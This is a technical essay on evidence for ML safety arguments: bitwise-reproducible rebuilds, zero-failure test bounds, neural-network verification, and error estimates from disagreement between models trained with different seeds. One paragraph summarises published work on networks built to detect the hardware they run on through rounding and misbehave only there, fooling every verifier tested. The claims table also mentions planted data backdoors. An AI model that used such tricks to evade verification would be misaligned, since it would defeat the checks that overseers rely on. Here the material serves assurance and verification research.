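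After an accident, investigators can get the weights that were running from a stored copy. They need a rebuild to find out how the model came to behave as it did. By repeating the run exactly, they can recover intermediate states that nobody saved, test each one for the faulty behavior, and narrow down when it appeared. If it appeared between steps 40,000 and 41,000, they can examine the data from those steps. They should treat what they find with caution, because a model trained with a different seed might have acquired the same fault at another point, or not at all.

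Bitwise control is also useful in experiments, especially when a change is supposed to have no effect. Suppose an engineer rewrites the data loader to make it faster. If the old and new versions give identical weights, the engineer knows without statistics that the rewrite did not affect that run. Without bitwise control, the weights would differ anyway, and the ordinary variation could hide a small bug.

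Some changes should affect the model, such as removing a suspicious set of documents. To measure that effect, a developer still needs several training runs with the documents and several without, using different seeds, as with the lender's corrected record.

### Claims and the evidence for them

The table lists claims that a developer might make in a safety argument. "Rebuild" means a bit-identical repeat of the whole recorded run.

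| Claim | Does a rebuild support it? | What else would support it, or is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| These weights came from the declared data, code and seed | Yes | A complete configuration record |
| The trainer used no undeclared data | Yes, for this run | Without a full rebuild, many auditors who together replay every step |
| Nobody altered the weights after release | Yes, but it is an expensive way to check | Comparing the file's hash with the published one |
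| The declared data contains no planted backdoor | No | Inspecting the data and testing the model for hidden triggers |
| The trainer did not pick a seed for a hidden purpose | No | A seed chosen by the client or by a public draw |
| A rewrite of the training code changed nothing in this run | Yes, if the new code gives the same weights | Repeating the check with other settings that the code supports |
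| Removing certain data makes a behavior less common | Only for one seed | Several seeds with the data and several without it |
| The converted model on the aircraft matches the trained one | No | Recording the conversion and testing the result on the aircraft's computer |
| The data and objective settle how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs | No | Stress tests of sibling models, which can refute the claim but not prove it |
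| The deployed model is accurate enough in its operating conditions | No | Statistical tests of that model under those conditions |
| The requirements describe what the users need | No | Review by people who know the task |

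## Whether sibling models matter when only one model is deployed

A hospital that buys an eye-scan classifier receives one file of weights. Other seeds might have produced sibling models that fail on the hospital's camera, but those models will never be used on patients. One objection is therefore that a safety argument should examine only the deployed model. Statistics supports this objection, because a tester can bound the failure rate of a frozen model, meaning one whose weights no longer change, without knowing anything about its training.

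### Testing the frozen model

Suppose that a model fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use, and that a tester draws N of those inputs at random. The chance that the model passes all N tests is (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.1% and N is 3,000, that chance is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and a model with a higher failure rate would pass even less often. A tester who sees 3,000 passes and no failures can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, confidence c that the failure rate is below p requires

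N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

tests without a failure. At 95% confidence this is close to 3/p. For a limit of 0.1%, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give 3,000 tests at 95% confidence and 4,600 at 99%. If the model fails once in 3,000 tests, the 95% bound rises to about 0.16%.

This calculation does not involve the seed or F*. It assumes that every test has the same chance of failure. Random sampling makes this true, because each draw has the same chance p of producing a failure before anyone knows which case will come up. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, apply the formula to software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. They test equal numbers of each age, and a 17-year-old is easier to mistake for an adult than a 12-year-old, so they treat the formula as a rule of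 thumb.

Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that regulators certify AI systems by sampling. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the certificate will cover. A tester then checks sampled outputs against that limit, without access to the weights.

Sampling is much less useful for very rare failures. Levy and Perl give the example of a car's emergency braking system with a limit of one failure per billion hours. Confirming that with the formula would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion about life-critical software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Levy and Perl's method avoids such long tests by fitting a normal curve to the model's confidence scores and estimating the failure rate from the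 curve's tail. In one comparison, on language models given text with typing errors, the method estimated a robustness score of 94.44% when the exact figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small, but it is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

### Proofs about one network

A proof can cover every input in a set, including inputs that a random sample would almost never contain. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest between programs that search for such proofs. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. In Le and Cao's robustness proofs, for example, the inputs were all the slightly altered versions of one image, and the output condition was that the label stays the same. The program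 has to prove that every input meeting the input condition also meets the output condition, or find one that doesn't. A correct result earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

The speed sensor model is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the true speed is 10, sensor 1 reads 10, and sensor 2 may read anything from 0 to 100. With weights (1, 0), the output is 1 × 10 plus 0 times the other reading, which is always 10. With weights (0.5, 0.5), it can be anywhere from 5 to 55, and with (0, 1), anywhere from 0 to 100. A developer who ships the (1, 0) model can therefore prove that a faulty sensor 2 does no harm at this or any other speed, even though the sibling models fail.

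The proof also covers off-distribution inputs, since sensor 2 never failed in the training data. But the developer had to anticipate that failure and write it as a condition on the inputs, which is easy for a sensor reading but hard for scans from the next camera the hospital buys.

Another weakness of proofs about larger networks is that verifiers usually assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that use rounding to detect the precision or the order of operations on the machine running them, and that misbehave only on a chosen type of machine. These networks misled every verifier tested.

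Reproducible arithmetic can help here, but the deployed system has to use it, not just the training process. Interval arithmetic tracks the lowest and highest value that each step could produce. Szász and colleagues show that it correctly bounds a rounded sum if the verifier knows an order of additions that gives the extreme result. If the deployed system always adds in one known order, the verifier can use that order.

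### What the bound leaves out

The zero-failure bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have an identical distribution, "not merely similar". Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software then stops doing its normal job. The supplier's operating records would usually leave out maintenance sessions, so a customer whose ordinary inputs occasionally include that combination will see failures that nobody would expect from the records, even though the inputs are otherwise the same.

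The size of the possible error is easy to calculate. Suppose that a speed model passes 3,000 random tests, all with both sensors working, and that in service a sensor has failed in 2% of cases. The bound limits the failure rate to 0.1% in the other 98% of cases and leaves it unlimited in the 2%. The overall rate could therefore be as high as

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%,

or 21 times the tested figure. A tester could fix this by sampling from real service, including the failures, but often has to test before there is any service to sample.

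Testing one model gives little support to claims about the pipeline that trained it. If a company argues that its training method produces safe classifiers, one tested classifier is a sample of one. The company can still use the test to argue that the deployed classifier is safe, but it can't reuse that argument for the next one.

For the same reason, the bound lapses when the developer retrains, since even a tiny change to the data can alter as many predictions as a new seed. Levy and Perl require a new certificate whenever someone materially updates the system or changes the range of inputs it has to handle. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much the old record is still worth. Let p_A be the old system's failure probability, and let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse.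 In the worst case, the new system fails as often as the old one with probability c and otherwise fails every time. Its expected failure probability can then be as high as

c × p_A + (1 − c).

If p_A is 0.1% and c is 99%, the worst case is about 1.1%, eleven times p_A. If the new model differs from the old one only in its seed, there is no reason in advance to expect either to be better, so c is around one half and the worst case is about 50%.

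This formula is very pessimistic, because even a short test would expose a model that always fails. But it shows that a developer who wants to carry old evidence forward needs a reason to believe that the new model is no worse. Knowing how much the pipeline's models differ would help to supply that reason, and finding out requires siblings. The alternative is to run the 3,000 tests again for every release, which may be practical if labels are cheap and releases are rare.

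Siblings also affect the test of a single model if the developer used the test to choose among them. Suppose that 20 siblings each have a true failure rate of 0.1%, and that each faces its own 3,000 random tests. Each has a 5% chance of passing them all, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A developer who ships whichever model passed, and reports only that model's test, will claim 95% confidence based on a result that was more likely than not to occur. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own method, which sets the age threshold after the test at the lowest value that catches every minor and so can make the software look more reliable than a threshold fixed beforehand would. With siblings, the developer can avoid the problem by choosing the model first and then testing it on fresh inputs. An auditor who sees only the shipped model and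 its test results can't tell whether the developer did this.

### Errors that siblings reveal

Siblings can also provide evidence about the deployed model's own errors, on inputs that nobody has labeled. Marx and colleagues used error rates to limit how often two models can conflict, and the same reasoning works in reverse. If each input has exactly one right label, at least one of two models that disagree on it is wrong. The share of inputs on which they disagree, d, can therefore be no larger than the sum of their error rates e₁ and e₂:

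d ≤ e₁ + e₂, so (e₁ + e₂)/2 ≥ d/2.

The models' average error is at least half their disagreement rate.

D'Amour and colleagues measured how often pairs of their image classifiers disagreed. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings, two copies of ResNet-50 trained with different seeds gave different labels to 50.9% of images. Their average error must therefore be at least about 25.5%, a bound that can be calculated without labels. The actual error, measured using the labels, was 74.1%. The table applies the same calculation to the other results, with all figures in percent.

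| Model and test images | Disagreement between two copies | Average error, at least | Actual average error | Same wrong label from both copies, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, held-out ImageNet | 16.0 | 8.0 | 24.1 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 50.9 | 25.5 | 74.1 | 23.2 |
| BiT, held-out ImageNet | 6.4 | 3.2 | 13.8 | 7.4 |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 25.3 | 12.7 | 48.0 | 22.7 |

The bound applies to the two models' average error, so in principle the deployed model could be right whenever they disagree. But if the developer picked its seed arbitrarily, the deployed model is a random draw from the group, and its expected error is the group's average. On ObjectNet, the 50 copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate, so any one of them would have an error rate close to that average.

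With more than two models, a developer can often get a stronger bound by counting votes on each image. If 20 of 50 siblings label a photograph "chair", 15 label it "bench" and 15 label it "stool", at least 30 of them are wrong whatever the object is. The pairwise calculation shows only that at least about a third are wrong, because it ignores that two models that disagree can both be wrong.

A bit-identical rebuild never disagrees with its original, so the calculation gives only a trivial lower bound of zero on the error, however many rebuilds are compared. Without bitwise control, Zhuang and colleagues' same-seed ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 14.68% of ImageNet test images, which implies an average error of at least 7.3%. A developer who makes training bitwise-reproducible has to change the seed to get such evidence.

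The disagreements also show where to test. A developer could run two speed models, say (1, 0) and (0, 1), on logs from vehicles in service. The models would agree until a sensor failed, and their first disagreement would point to a condition the developer may never have considered. The developer could then write a stress test for that condition and run it on the model that will ship. The same approach would find )( among the parentheses strings even if nobody knew that the networks had learned two rules.

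Agreement is much weaker evidence, because siblings can all be wrong together. If both speed sensors fail and read 0, every pair of weights gives the answer 0, so the models agree whatever the true speed is. The last column of the table gives a minimum for such shared mistakes in real classifiers. Two copies of ResNet-50 agree on 49.1% of ObjectNet images. They can both be right on at most 25.9%, their average accuracy, so they must give the same wrong label on at least 23.2%. BiT's copies disagree half as often, but their minimum for shared mistakes is almost the same.

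Engineers met this problem earlier, when they tried to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. Butler and Finelli argue that the key assumption of this approach, that separately written versions fail independently, is problematic. Sibling models have more in common than such programs do, since they share data, architecture and objective.

Another limitation is that a full sibling takes as much computing to train as the original model. A developer could avoid most of that computing by changing only the fine-tuning seed. But models that share a pretraining run agree more closely than models from separate runs, as Chang and colleagues found for refusals, so comparing these siblings would miss many of the disagreements that full retraining would reveal.

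### Disagreement as an estimate of error

In some experiments, the rate at which two models disagree has been close to their actual error rate, although two models with error rate ε could disagree on anything from 0 to 2ε of the inputs. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained 100 image classifiers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, varying only the initial weights. The average error was 33.7%, and pairs of networks disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. When only the data order varied, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. A developer could therefore have estimated the error to within about three percentage points by training a second model and counting disagreements, without labels for the test images.

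Jiang and colleagues prove that the two quantities are equal on average if the siblings as a group are calibrated, meaning that the share of siblings that choose a label matches how often that label is right. Consider the photographs that 70% of siblings label "cat" and 30% label "dog". If the group is calibrated, 70% of these photographs really are cats. Two siblings picked at random then disagree on

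0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%

of them. A single sibling says "dog" for 30% of the cats and "cat" for 70% of the dogs, which gives an error rate of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, also 42%. The lower bound for the same photographs would be 21%.

The result would be most valuable on unfamiliar inputs, where labels are scarce, but the evidence there is mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four types of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on all four. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to the error except in three combinations of training and test types, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. They call these observations preliminary.

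D'Amour and colleagues' figures don't fit the equality between disagreement and error well. On ObjectNet, disagreement would have underestimated ResNet-50's error by 23 points and BiT's by almost as much. On held-out ImageNet, disagreement was also too low, at 16.0% against an error of 24.1%. One possible reason is that Jiang and colleagues' networks fit their training data almost perfectly, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet does not.

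Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the method is circular. It works if the siblings are calibrated on the new data, but checking this requires labels for that data, and a developer who has those labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after seeing a draft of the note.

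Kirsch and Gal tested the assumption that calibration carries over from familiar data. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet pictures of the same ten categories. On both test sets, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the inputs where a developer most needs an estimate.

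Kirsch and Gal also found that error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, apart from a constant offset. Disagreement may therefore be a useful warning even though calibration does not explain why it works. A developer could use it to rank batches of unlabeled inputs by expected error and pay to label the worst ones.

The theory linking sibling disagreement to error also applies to a single model that outputs probabilities, because a calibrated model's probabilities already imply its error rate. Someone who holds that only the deployed model matters could therefore use that model's confidence to estimate its error. But single networks are usually overconfident, as Jiang and colleagues note, while groups of siblings tend to be better calibrated.

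The lower bound of half the disagreement rate does not depend on calibration, so Kirsch and Gal's criticism doesn't affect it, but it does require each input to have only one right label. A photograph of a desk with a chair beside it might fairly be labeled "desk" or "chair", and two chatbots can give different but equally good answers to the same question. Where the condition holds, the bound is valid but loose. In D'Amour and colleagues' four comparisons, it was between a quarter and a third of the actual error.
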